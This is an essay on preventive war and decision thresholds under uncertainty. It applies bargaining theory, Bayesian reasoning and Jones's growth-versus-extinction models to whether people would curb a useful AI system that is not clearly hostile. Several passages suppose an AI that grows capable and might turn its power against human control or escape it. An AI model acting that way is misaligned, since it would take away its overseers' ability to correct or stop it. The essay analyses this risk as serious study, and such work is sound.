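# Preventive action against an uncertain threat, and whether anyone would curb an AI that is useful and not clearly hostile

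## Preventive action, pre-emptive action and the case of a rising AI

Preventive action is the use of force or restriction to stop a possible future threat from developing, while no attack is imminent. Historians have found this reasoning behind decisions to go to war across nearly three thousand years, usually when one state feared the consequences of another's growing strength. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently begun to apply it to rival countries' AI projects and to AI systems themselves. Preventive action relies on a forecast that may be wrong, since the target might never have become dangerous, but waiting risks letting a real threat develop.

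### Prevention and pre-emption

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. A state that expects to decline fears bargaining from a weaker position, facing growing demands from its rival, and perhaps fighting a later war on worse terms, so it concludes that fighting is "better now than later". The expected shift in power matters more than the particular dispute between the two states.

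Pre-emptive action means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967, although some scholars dispute the label. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a clear case of prevention, because Israel feared that Iraq would have nuclear weapons some years later and no Iraqi attack was imminent. Levy adds that the motives differ. Pre-emptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one in the short term because they expect a worse one later. Preventers may still prefer the other side to look like the aggressor. German leaders in 1914, for example, wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

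Politicians blur the line between preventive and pre-emptive action because a strike against an imminent attack is easier to justify under law and common morality. The George W. Bush administration presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emptive, but Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, classes it as preventive because its aim was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons.

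Levy treats prevention as a motive or strategy rather than treating "preventive wars" as a type of war, because the label combines a cause and its effect. Most wars have several causes, and nobody has settled how strong the preventive motive must be for a war to count as preventive. Levy can think of no war for which that motive was sufficient by itself. Similarly, a government that restricts an AI company may fear the company's system and also want leverage over the company, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of fear.

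Levy argues that the motive for preventive war is stronger when the shift in power is large rather than small, and permanent rather than temporary. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to pass, which Levy considers critical to their choice of appeasement. A fast shift also strengthens the motive because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms. Even a limited shift can provoke a strike if it takes the rival past a threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons. The motive is weaker when the declining state has other ways to protect itself, or when war now would bring heavy losses. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". States often let the shift happen. Britain did not fight the United States over its rise at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to keep the Soviet Union or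 China from getting the bomb.

Levy also reserves the term for military responses to a loss of relative military power. Others extend it to any action against a grave future threat, but Levy objects that such a broad definition makes causes harder to tell apart. The broader sense is hard to avoid for AI, because pausing a training run is not an act of war and the power in question may pass from people to a machine.

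### The commitment problem

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than a fight would. Any failure to agree on one therefore needs explaining. One explanation, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem, in which a rising party cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

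*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) illustrates preventive action with a small game. Two parties divide 10 tokens today and another 10 tomorrow. The rising party proposes each division, and the declining party accepts or fights. A fight on either day costs each side 5 tokens, cancels any earlier division and gives the winner all 20. The declining party has an 80% chance of winning a fight today but only a 30% chance tomorrow.

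Fighting today is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining party. Suppose the rising party offers all 10 tokens today and promises 2 more tomorrow. Both would gain from this deal. The declining party would get 12 tokens instead of 11, and the rising party would keep 8 instead of losing an expected 1 in a fight today. But tomorrow, a fight would be worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token to the declining party, which would have to give up the 10 it already holds. It could no longer credibly threaten to fight, so the rising party could keep all 10 of tomorrow's tokens. The declining party foresees this and fights today, because the offer is worth only 10 tokens to it and fighting is worth 11.

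The promise fails because the odds change. If the declining party's chance of winning had stayed at 80%, it could have answered a broken promise with a fight worth 11 tokens, and the rising party would have had to hand over at least one more token to avoid it. The declining party's present advantage also matters. If its chance today were 70%, fighting would be worth only 9 tokens, and the rising party could hand over all 9 immediately without promising anything.

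Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives the general condition: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between all there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by force. In his model of war, let *d* be the fraction of the value that fighting destroys and *Δ* the rise in the stronger-growing side's probability of winning. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight when

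*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a fifth of the value, the probability has to move by more than 25 percentage points in a single period. A jump of 40 points is enough, but not if it is spread over ten periods, because each step is then small enough for the two sides to bargain over. If war destroys half the value or more, no shift is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

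Fearon's own condition is *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining side's cost of war and *δ* is the weight of the next period relative to this one. Here the cost of war falls once instead of reducing the value of every later period. As the two sides become more patient, that cost therefore matters less, and a smaller shift in the chances of winning is enough to meet the condition. The argument for striking thus depends heavily on how much destruction a war leaves behind, and for how long.

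In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Russian leaders in 1914 might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an Austrian and German attack. The promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there whatever its leaders had intended. Powell describes a separate reason to attack, which is that a state may prefer one attempt to remove a threat over paying for deterrence indefinitely.

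Real people follow this logic only in part. Abbink and colleagues had students in Nanjing play the game. When the shift in power was large and the rising player's promise was not binding, the declining players fought on the first day in 56.6% of rounds, where theory predicts 100%. They fought in 41.0% of rounds when their chance of winning started at 70%, and in 44.3% when the promise was binding, where theory predicts zero in both cases. The declining players had reason to fear waiting. In the first version, rising players who reached the second day offered on average less than half a token of the 10. Their earlier announcements of what they would offer had no measurable effect on the decision to fight.

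Evidence from actual wars is harder to find, because the theory concerns what leaders expected, while the usual data record the power that states had at the time. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model of each state's future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. Across pairs of states, the higher one state's predicted chance of winning a future war, the more likely the other was to start a war against it. This supports the theory, though the forecasts may not match what leaders believed. Levy also warns that standard measures of national power miss sudden jumps, such as those caused by a finished railway or a new weapons technology, and these jumps ought to matter most.

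### Two ways to be wrong

An actor facing a possible threat can make two mistakes.

| | The target was becoming a threat | The target was not becoming a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor strikes or restricts** | Correct action, if the measure works | False positive (mistaken strike): the actor and the target bear the costs, and no threat is removed |
| **The actor holds back** | False negative (missed threat): the harm comes, from a stronger opponent | Correct restraint |

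Unless the evidence improves, reducing the risk of acting against a false threat increases the risk of failing to act against a real one, and vice versa. The relative harm of these two errors determines the strike threshold, which is the lowest probability of a real threat at which acting has a better expected result than not acting.

Neither error can occur in the models of Fearon and Powell, where both sides know the odds and each other's aims. The commitment problem arises in these models if a rising party will take what its new strength allows, even if it is not malicious. Uncertainty about its intentions is a further difficulty, and resolving it does not always bring peace. Powell points to Britain in 1939, whose leaders moved towards war as they grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

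### Three targets, and the question about AI

Preventive action could target a weapons programme, a rival's AI project or an AI system itself, and arguments about one target do not automatically apply to another. A weapons programme belongs to a state, and the danger is what that state would do with the weapons. Nearly all the historical evidence concerns targets of this kind.

A rival's AI project is the chips, data centres and people that another state or company is using to build advanced AI. The bargaining theory applies here with little change, since the parties are still governments or firms and one of them is rising. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence, and describes a risk of "pre-emptive" war that Levy would call preventive. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang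 have proposed that great powers deter one another by threatening attacks on each other's AI projects, a scheme they call MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to them, recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead of such threats. According to the newsletter *Import AI 430*, a study by the research organisation RAND ties the odds of a preventive attack to leaders' beliefs about advanced AI.

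When the target is an AI system, one party has built the other. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He argues that a conflict between humanity and an AI with broadly human abilities would be especially prone to commitment problems, because the AI's capabilities could grow in rapid, discontinuous jumps. One of his remedies is to cap those gains. Fearon had already noted that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own new strength. With an AI, though, the side that stands to lose power controls how fast that happens, because the developer decides whether to train a stronger version. As long as developers keep that control and competitors don't force them to build stronger systems, the claim that fighting now is better than any deal is much weaker for an AI system than for a rising state.

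Suppose an AI system is growing more capable, earns money for its developer and helps the people who use it. It has shown no clear hostility, but it might be a hostile AI, one that would use its power against human control or human interests if it had enough. What evidence would justify curbing it, and would those able to curb it accept what they would lose by doing so? Curbing covers any measure that limits the system, from pausing its training to withdrawing it from use or destroying the hardware it runs on.

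Israel gave up nothing useful when it destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, because nobody in Israel relied on it. A developer that withdraws a popular AI, by contrast, loses revenue, and a government that orders the withdrawal takes a working tool from its voters and perhaps from its own offices. The people who decide would therefore bear the harm of a mistaken withdrawal, which gives them a reason to wait regardless of how strong the evidence is.

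An AI's intentions are also harder to learn than a state's. Iraq's leaders knew what they wanted the reactor for, and a spy or defector could in principle have told Israel. Goldstein lists the opacity of AI systems as one likely cause of conflict, because even people with direct access to a system cannot understand how it works. Its makers may not know whether it is hostile, and then no insider could reveal its intentions.

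Those who worry about an AI, however, have milder options than a military attack. A developer can pause training, restrict what the system may do or withdraw it from some uses. Levy finds that states are less inclined to preventive war when they have other ways to secure their future, and the same should hold for people worried about an AI. A mild, reversible restriction does less harm if the AI turns out not to be hostile, so weaker evidence can justify it. It may also do less to stop a hostile system, especially one that grows more capable while the restriction is in force.

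## How probable a threat must be to justify a strike

How strong the evidence for a measure must be depends on the harm and expense it causes and on how effective it is. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real and *L* the harm it would do. Let *C* be the harm and expense of striking, which are incurred whether or not the threat is real. Let *e* be the strike's effectiveness, the share of the expected harm from the threat that it averts if the threat is real.

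### The strike threshold

An actor who holds back faces an expected loss of *pL*. An actor who strikes pays *C* for certain and still faces the harm that the strike fails to avert, which is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average. Striking therefore has the better expected result when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

and the strike threshold is *C*/(*eL*). If a strike costs 10, the threat would do harm of 100 and the strike averts half of that harm, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 100), or 20%. At exactly that probability, both choices have an expected loss of 20.

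Comparing the two possible errors gives the same result. A mistaken strike wastes 10, while a missed threat means a net loss of 40, because a strike would have used 10 to avert harm of 50. Since the second error is four times as bad as the first, the actor should accept up to four mistaken strikes for every correct one.

A less effective strike needs stronger evidence to justify it. If the strike averted only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 100%, and if it made the threat worse, no probability would be high enough. Estimates of *e* for military strikes come mostly from a few attacks on nuclear programmes.

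When a milder measure is available, a threat must be more probable to justify a drastic one. Suppose an AI would do 100 units of harm if the threat were real. Its developer could restrict what it may do, which would lose 1 unit of benefit and avert a tenth of the harm, or withdraw it, which would lose 10 units and avert half. The restriction is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat passes 10%. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing above 20%, but it is better than the restriction only above 22.5%.

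The formula compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence. It also treats the target as passive, although a target that expects a strike may change its behaviour.

### Whose losses count

Two actors who agree on every fact can still have different thresholds if they count different losses. Suppose an AI could do harm of 1,000, of which its developer would bear only 2%, or 20, with the rest falling on other people. Withdrawing the AI would cause a loss of 10 and avert half the harm. The threshold for society is 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%, while the threshold for the developer is 10/(0.5 × 20), or 100%. At any probability between the two, withdrawing the AI would benefit society at the developer's expense.

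The firm in this example pays the whole cost of withdrawal, which makes the gap as wide as possible. If customers bore half the cost, the firm's threshold would drop to 50%. Making the firm liable for more of the harm would also lower its threshold. If it bore 20% of the harm and the full cost of withdrawal, the threshold would be 10%.

Governments also leave out losses to people in other countries. In a 2008 book review in the London Review of Books, Jeremy Waldron criticises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on carbon emissions. Sunstein counted only costs and benefits to Americans, though he accepted that this might be morally inappropriate when one country's emissions harm another's citizens.

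Ignoring other people's losses can also make an actor strike too readily. If a strike causes losses of 10, but 6 of that falls on foreigners whom the striker disregards, the 20% threshold in the earlier example drops to 8%. A developer considering whether to curb its own AI is in the opposite position, because it would bear much of the loss from curbing the AI but little of the harm the AI might do.

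### What an alarm is worth

An actor must estimate *p*, and evidence of danger is easy to misread when dangerous targets are rare. Suppose 2% of targets are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

Out of 10,000 targets, 200 are dangerous and the test flags 160 of them. Of the 9,800 harmless ones, it flags 490. That makes 650 flagged targets, of which 160 are dangerous, so a flagged target is dangerous about one time in four. Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

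P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 24.6%.

A flagged threat has only a 24.6% probability of being real, though someone who heard only that the test catches 80% of real threats might take a flag as near proof. That probability is still above the 20% threshold in the first example, so acting on the flag would be right even though about three in four strikes would be mistaken. A mistaken strike therefore does not show that the decision to strike was bad. No flag would be enough for the firm with a threshold of 100%.

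The value of the evidence depends on how much more often dangerous targets produce it than harmless ones do. Here the ratio is 16 to 1. If harmless targets set off the test 60% of the time, a flag would raise the probability only from 2% to about 2.6%. A second flag from an independent, equally accurate test would raise the probability from 24.6% to about 84%. If both tests relied on the same informant or the same flawed measurement, the second flag would add much less.

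### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind gave the name "one percent doctrine" to a rule he attributed to Dick Cheney, the American vice president from 2001 to 2009. In Waldron's retelling, Cheney learned two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar. When his advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered help with a nuclear device, Cheney replied that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get the bomb "as a certainty in terms of our response".

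Acting on a 1% chance makes sense whenever the harm it would avert is at least 100 times the harm and expense of acting. Questioning the scientists, for example, would have done little harm compared with the destruction of a city. Treating the 1% chance as a certainty is much harder to defend. If a measure would avert 50 units of harm, it is worth at most 50 units when the threat is certain and at most 0.5 when the chance is 1%. A government that follows the doctrine may therefore accept 100 times as much harm and expense as the threat justifies.

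The doctrine also produces many false positives. A government that received 1,000 unrelated warnings, each with a 1% chance of being true, would act on about 990 that were false. Waldron describes how American authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of landmarks inside digital images. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003, but the suspicion turned out to be false.

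Waldron supposes that officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Even at one in five, an invasion had to prevent five times as much harm as it caused to be justified. The doctrine gave officials no reason to estimate the harm an invasion would cause, which Waldron thinks included tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and a seemingly endless occupation.

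Supporters of the one per cent doctrine did not apply it to every danger. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, notes that it covered military, security and terrorist threats, while the American government made no such response to climate change. The decision to act therefore depended largely on which improbable threats supporters selected, when it should have depended more on how probable each threat was.

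### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental law is a related idea. It broadly holds that regulators need not wait for proof of harm before they act, though its wording varies considerably. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the strike threshold, since it rules out waiting for certainty but still requires measures to be cost-effective. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which came from a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

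In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Banning genetically modified rice may protect the natural stock, but it may also leave people hungry. Long trials of a new drug may prevent a disaster like thalidomide while patients die of the disease it would have treated. If regulators must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, they can neither approve the drug nor hold it back.

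Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign, so a new technology looks more dangerous than its absence. They also focus on hazards that come easily to mind and on how bad an outcome would be, without asking how likely it is. They don't notice the side effects of regulation, so in terms of the strike threshold, they consider *L* but neglect *C*.

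The objection also applies to security. In *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016), Sunstein describes how supporters of mass surveillance invoke precaution against terrorism, while opponents invoke it against the loss of privacy and liberty. In an argument about AI, people who want to withdraw a system could likewise demand proof that it is safe, and people who depend on it could demand proof that withdrawing it will do no harm.

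Sunstein nevertheless defends two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. One reason is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. The other is that regulators may face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they don't know the probabilities and have no reliable *p* to put into the formula.

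This reply makes a fair case for caution about an AI that might permanently escape human control, and it favours reversible measures over irreversible ones, but it does not settle which precautions are worth taking. Sunstein warns that regulation may itself cause irreversible harm, and that eliminating the worst case sometimes creates far more serious problems than it solves. Pausing a training run, for example, could delay a cure, and the resulting deaths would be irreversible even though developers could later resume the run.

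### When the harm is extinction

If the harm is large enough, almost any probability passes the threshold. For the strike that costs 10 and averts half the harm, raising the harm from 100 to a billion lowers the threshold from 20% to one in 50 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so a vague suspicion would be enough to justify action. Anyone who counts future generations among the victims of human extinction will put *L* even higher.

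This reasoning holds the cost of the strike fixed while the harm grows, but the strike might also cause a catastrophe. An attack on a rival's data centres could lead to nuclear war, for instance, and a halt by one developer could leave a less careful one in the lead. Let *q* be the probability that the strike itself causes a harm as large as the one it is meant to prevent. Acting is then better only when *peL* exceeds *C* + *qL*, which makes the threshold

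*C*/(*eL*) + *q*/*e*.

As *L* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second does not change. If the strike averts half the harm and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the threshold never falls below 2%, however terrible extinction would be. Ordinary costs such as lost revenue become negligible beside extinction, but whoever proposes a strike must still show that the danger from the AI is sufficiently larger than the danger from the strike.

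The benefits of a powerful AI may also be very large, and forgoing them counts toward *C*. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to weigh such benefits against the danger.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries some chance of killing everyone. Death has a value of zero. Jones calls his annual risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

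He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the annual risk multiplied by six is less than the growth rate. This is the same threshold as for a strike, applied to a halt that removes the whole danger. Halting costs 10% of consumption and the harm equals six years of consumption, so the threshold is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. At an annual risk of 2%, society should stop immediately, while at 1% it should carry on until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

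How soon society reaches that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. When *γ* is 2, it stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, the risk is 2%.

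The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. In Jones's calibration for *γ* = 2, an average American today has a well-being of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone already at six-sevenths of the maximum has little reason to risk their life for more consumption. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption can make up for almost any risk.

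Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and in some versions the AI also halves the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
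|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly changes the answer, but longer lives change it a great deal. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people get richer. In the model, dying of cancer and being killed by an AI are equally bad, so a cure for cancer can offset a risk from AI. The case for halting an AI is therefore much weaker if it will bring large medical advances, and anyone using the figures in the last two columns should consider how likely life expectancy is to double.

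Using these figures as strike thresholds also assumes that a halt removes the whole risk. With *γ* at 2 and growth of 10%, the threshold would rise from 4.9% to about 9% if a halt cost the same but averted only half the risk.

Giving more weight to the future can favour either caution or risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI brings no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, even with *γ* at 3, because future people would live longer too. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year but each lives twice as long, so the population doubles. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that.

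Many people would reject that bargain. As Jones points out, his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. The acceptable risk is lower for anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than that. Jones also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while safety research reduces the risk. Tom Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model and, after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, reported that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

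*Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* raises a different objection, which is that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, will harm humans. If it might not, *p* is the probability that an AI is misaligned multiplied by the probability that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. If the first is 8% and the second is 50%, the risk of extinction is 4%. With *γ* at 2 and growth of 10%, a 4% risk is just low enough to accept, but an 8% risk is too high.

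In Jones's model, the poor should accept more risk than the rich because they have more to gain from growth. In slides, Jones (2025) puts the acceptable risk at 33% with logarithmic utility and at 2% or less with *γ* at 2 or 3. He adds that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If that is true of the people who run AI companies, they would keep developing AI at risks most of their customers would refuse, even if they counted every loss to other people as their own.

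Another option besides stopping is to spend money on reducing the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He notes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations aren't valued at all.

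A risk of 0.3% is lower than every figure in the table above. On Jones's assumptions, a risk of that size would justify large spending on safety but not abandoning the technology.

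## Strikes on mistaken evidence: al-Shifa in 1998 and Iraq in 2003

On 20 August 1998, American warships destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. They fired 13 cruise missiles at it, according to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (1998), a journal on chemical and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania 13 days earlier, and officials in Washington believed the factory was making an ingredient of the nerve gas VX with Osama bin Laden's money. The factory made medicines, and no independent evidence has confirmed that it made anything else. In March 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stocks of weapons that Iraq had destroyed years before.

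### The case against al-Shifa

The strike was partly retaliation, and other missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan the same day. But according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, officials included the factory to reduce the chance that bin Laden would have nerve gas for a later attack.

The CIA's physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the plant. It tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical from which VX can be made. President Clinton later asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, and Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes there, set out the rest of the case in April 2000 in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000). They explained that officials had inferred the plant's tie to Sudan's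 military weapons corporation from the soil sample, the corporation's chemical weapons work and bin Laden's donations to it. Officials had therefore used the same sample to support two claims, that the plant handled a nerve gas ingredient and that it belonged to the army's weapons makers.

The evidence tying bin Laden to the plant was thinner. One informant claimed he had invested in it, another claimed he owned it, and the plant's manager lived in a house bin Laden had once occupied. Officials did not know that a businessman named Salah Idris had acquired the plant. They were aware that its directors had been in contact with Iraqi officials from the VX programme. But the plant had a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs, so a harmless company might have had some of the same contacts. Senior State Department officials thought they had independently received the same warning about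 nerve gas, but the 9/11 Commission found that they and Clarke's staff were probably relying on a single report.

McCarthy had at first warned Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. The day before the strike, CIA director George Tenet said his agency was still trying to close gaps in what it knew about the target, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sudanese factory destroyed by US now a shrine*. Berger later said he had thought about what might happen if the government spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. His reasoning resembles the one percent doctrine because it considered how terrible a missed threat would be instead of estimating how likely it was.

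Clinton removed a tannery from the target list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much damage. Officials could not weigh the harm of striking al-Shifa in the same way, because they misunderstood what it was. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the defence secretary, William Cohen, said afterwards that the United States had not known the plant made medicines, even though Washington had approved the plant's contract under a United Nations programme. Officials therefore left most of the strike's likely harm out of their decision, which made weak evidence look sufficient.

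They could also have sought an inspection. A Sudanese minister had told Human Rights Watch (1998) in November 1997 that a United Nations technical mission could look for chemical weapons, although he insisted that it would have to declare at the end that there were none. An inspection might have failed or come too late to find anything, but it would have done very little harm compared with destroying the plant.

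### What later examination found

American officials said EMPTA had no commercial use and did not occur naturally. A spokesperson for the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons said it had legitimate uses, as Democracy Now! reported at the time. EMPTA also forms when VX breaks down. Even if the laboratory result was correct, the chemical could have come from something stored or carried near the plant. Earlier suspicions about Sudan had concerned mustard gas and other sites, not al-Shifa, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

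Idris commissioned his own tests of samples from the ruins. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance it breaks down into. The missing EMPTA proves little, because chemists who added EMPTA to Sudanese soil could recover less than 2% of it after five days. EMPA probably lasts for years, so its absence is better evidence that the plant had not been leaking EMPTA. The rapid breakdown also raises a question about the CIA's sample, which a laboratory reportedly analysed a month after collection. For EMPTA to survive that long, the soil must have held much more of it at first, or something must have slowed its decay.

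Daniel Benjamin, who had worked on Clinton's National Security Council, disputed the value of these tests in The New York Review of Books in 2002. He pointed out that Idris was suing the United States, that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took samples, and that Thomas Tullius, the Boston chemist who announced the findings, had never visited the site or published his results. These objections are reasonable, but American officials had refused the checks that could have answered them. They opposed a United Nations inspection and, according to Human Rights Watch, would not let an independent laboratory analyse the original soil. The American courts did not examine the evidence either. In 2010, an appeals court ruled that the decision to strike was a political question and dismissed the owners' suit (Griffith, 2010).

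In an earlier article in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin and Steven Simon found partial support for the strike in the testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who described al-Qaeda's work on chemical weapons in Khartoum. But al-Fadl had left al-Qaeda by 1996, and al-Shifa did not open until 1997. His testimony makes it more plausible that bin Laden wanted such weapons in Sudan, but it is hardly evidence about this factory. Clinton, Berger, Tenet and Clarke all told the 9/11 Commission that their judgement had been right, while the commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. Al-Shifa was probably a false positive, though nobody has ruled out that someone once handled EMPTA nearby.

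### The lost medicines

The missiles killed one person and injured eleven, according to Human Rights Watch. The loss of the plant's output may have killed many more. Sudan's government claimed that the factory produced nearly half of the country's medicine, including malaria drugs, and the Indian magazine Frontline puts the plant's share of essential medicines at 90%. Neither source explains how its figure was calculated. The two figures may measure different things, since a plant could dominate domestic production while most patients used imports.

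The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from Werner Daum, then Germany's ambassador to Sudan. In 2001 he called several tens of thousands "a reasonable guess". The linguist Noam Chomsky repeated the estimate in an interview and attributed it partly to Human Rights Watch. The organisation's communications director replied that it had done no research on the question (Bogert 2002, *Noam needs a fact checker*). Chomsky then quoted Daum and agreed that there had been no serious studies (Chomsky 2002, *Noam Chomsky replies*). A proper estimate would need to establish how much medicine Sudan lost, how quickly imports replaced it, and how many patients died because they went without it. It would also have to separate these deaths from those caused by the famine and civil war in the south. Human Rights Watch had warned that aid agencies were withdrawing American staff and postponing relief there,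 which is compatible with Benjamin's later statement that Sudan had not blocked any aid in response to the strike.

Whether the strike was worth its risks could depend on the size of this unmeasured loss. Bin Laden had reportedly spoken of wanting at least 10,000 casualties. If the strike was certain to prevent an attack on that scale and led to 10 deaths, a 0.1% probability that the attack would otherwise have happened would have justified the strike on a count of lives alone, but no probability would have been high enough if the strike led to 20,000 deaths. Al-Shifa resembles a widely used AI more closely than a military site such as Osirak does, in that ordinary people depended on what it produced. Those people lived in Sudan, however, so the officials who ordered the strike did not have to answer to them.

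### What analysts believed about Iraq

That summer, Iraq was obstructing the United Nations inspectors who had been dismantling its weapons programmes since the Gulf War of 1991. In July 1998, inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a record of chemical and biological munitions from the war with Iran, but Iraqi officials stopped them from copying it. According to a press account cited in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, the record showed that Iraq had used far fewer chemical weapons than it claimed, which suggested that thousands of bombs were still hidden. Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspectors in August, and they left in December. For the next four years, foreign governments had little direct evidence of what Iraq was doing.

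In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They wrote this national intelligence estimate in about three weeks at the request of senators. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme because it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding it.

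Much of the nuclear argument depended on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy, the agency with the most technical expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. Iraq already made a rocket with casings of the same diameter, 81 millimetres. Most of the other agencies still sided with the CIA.

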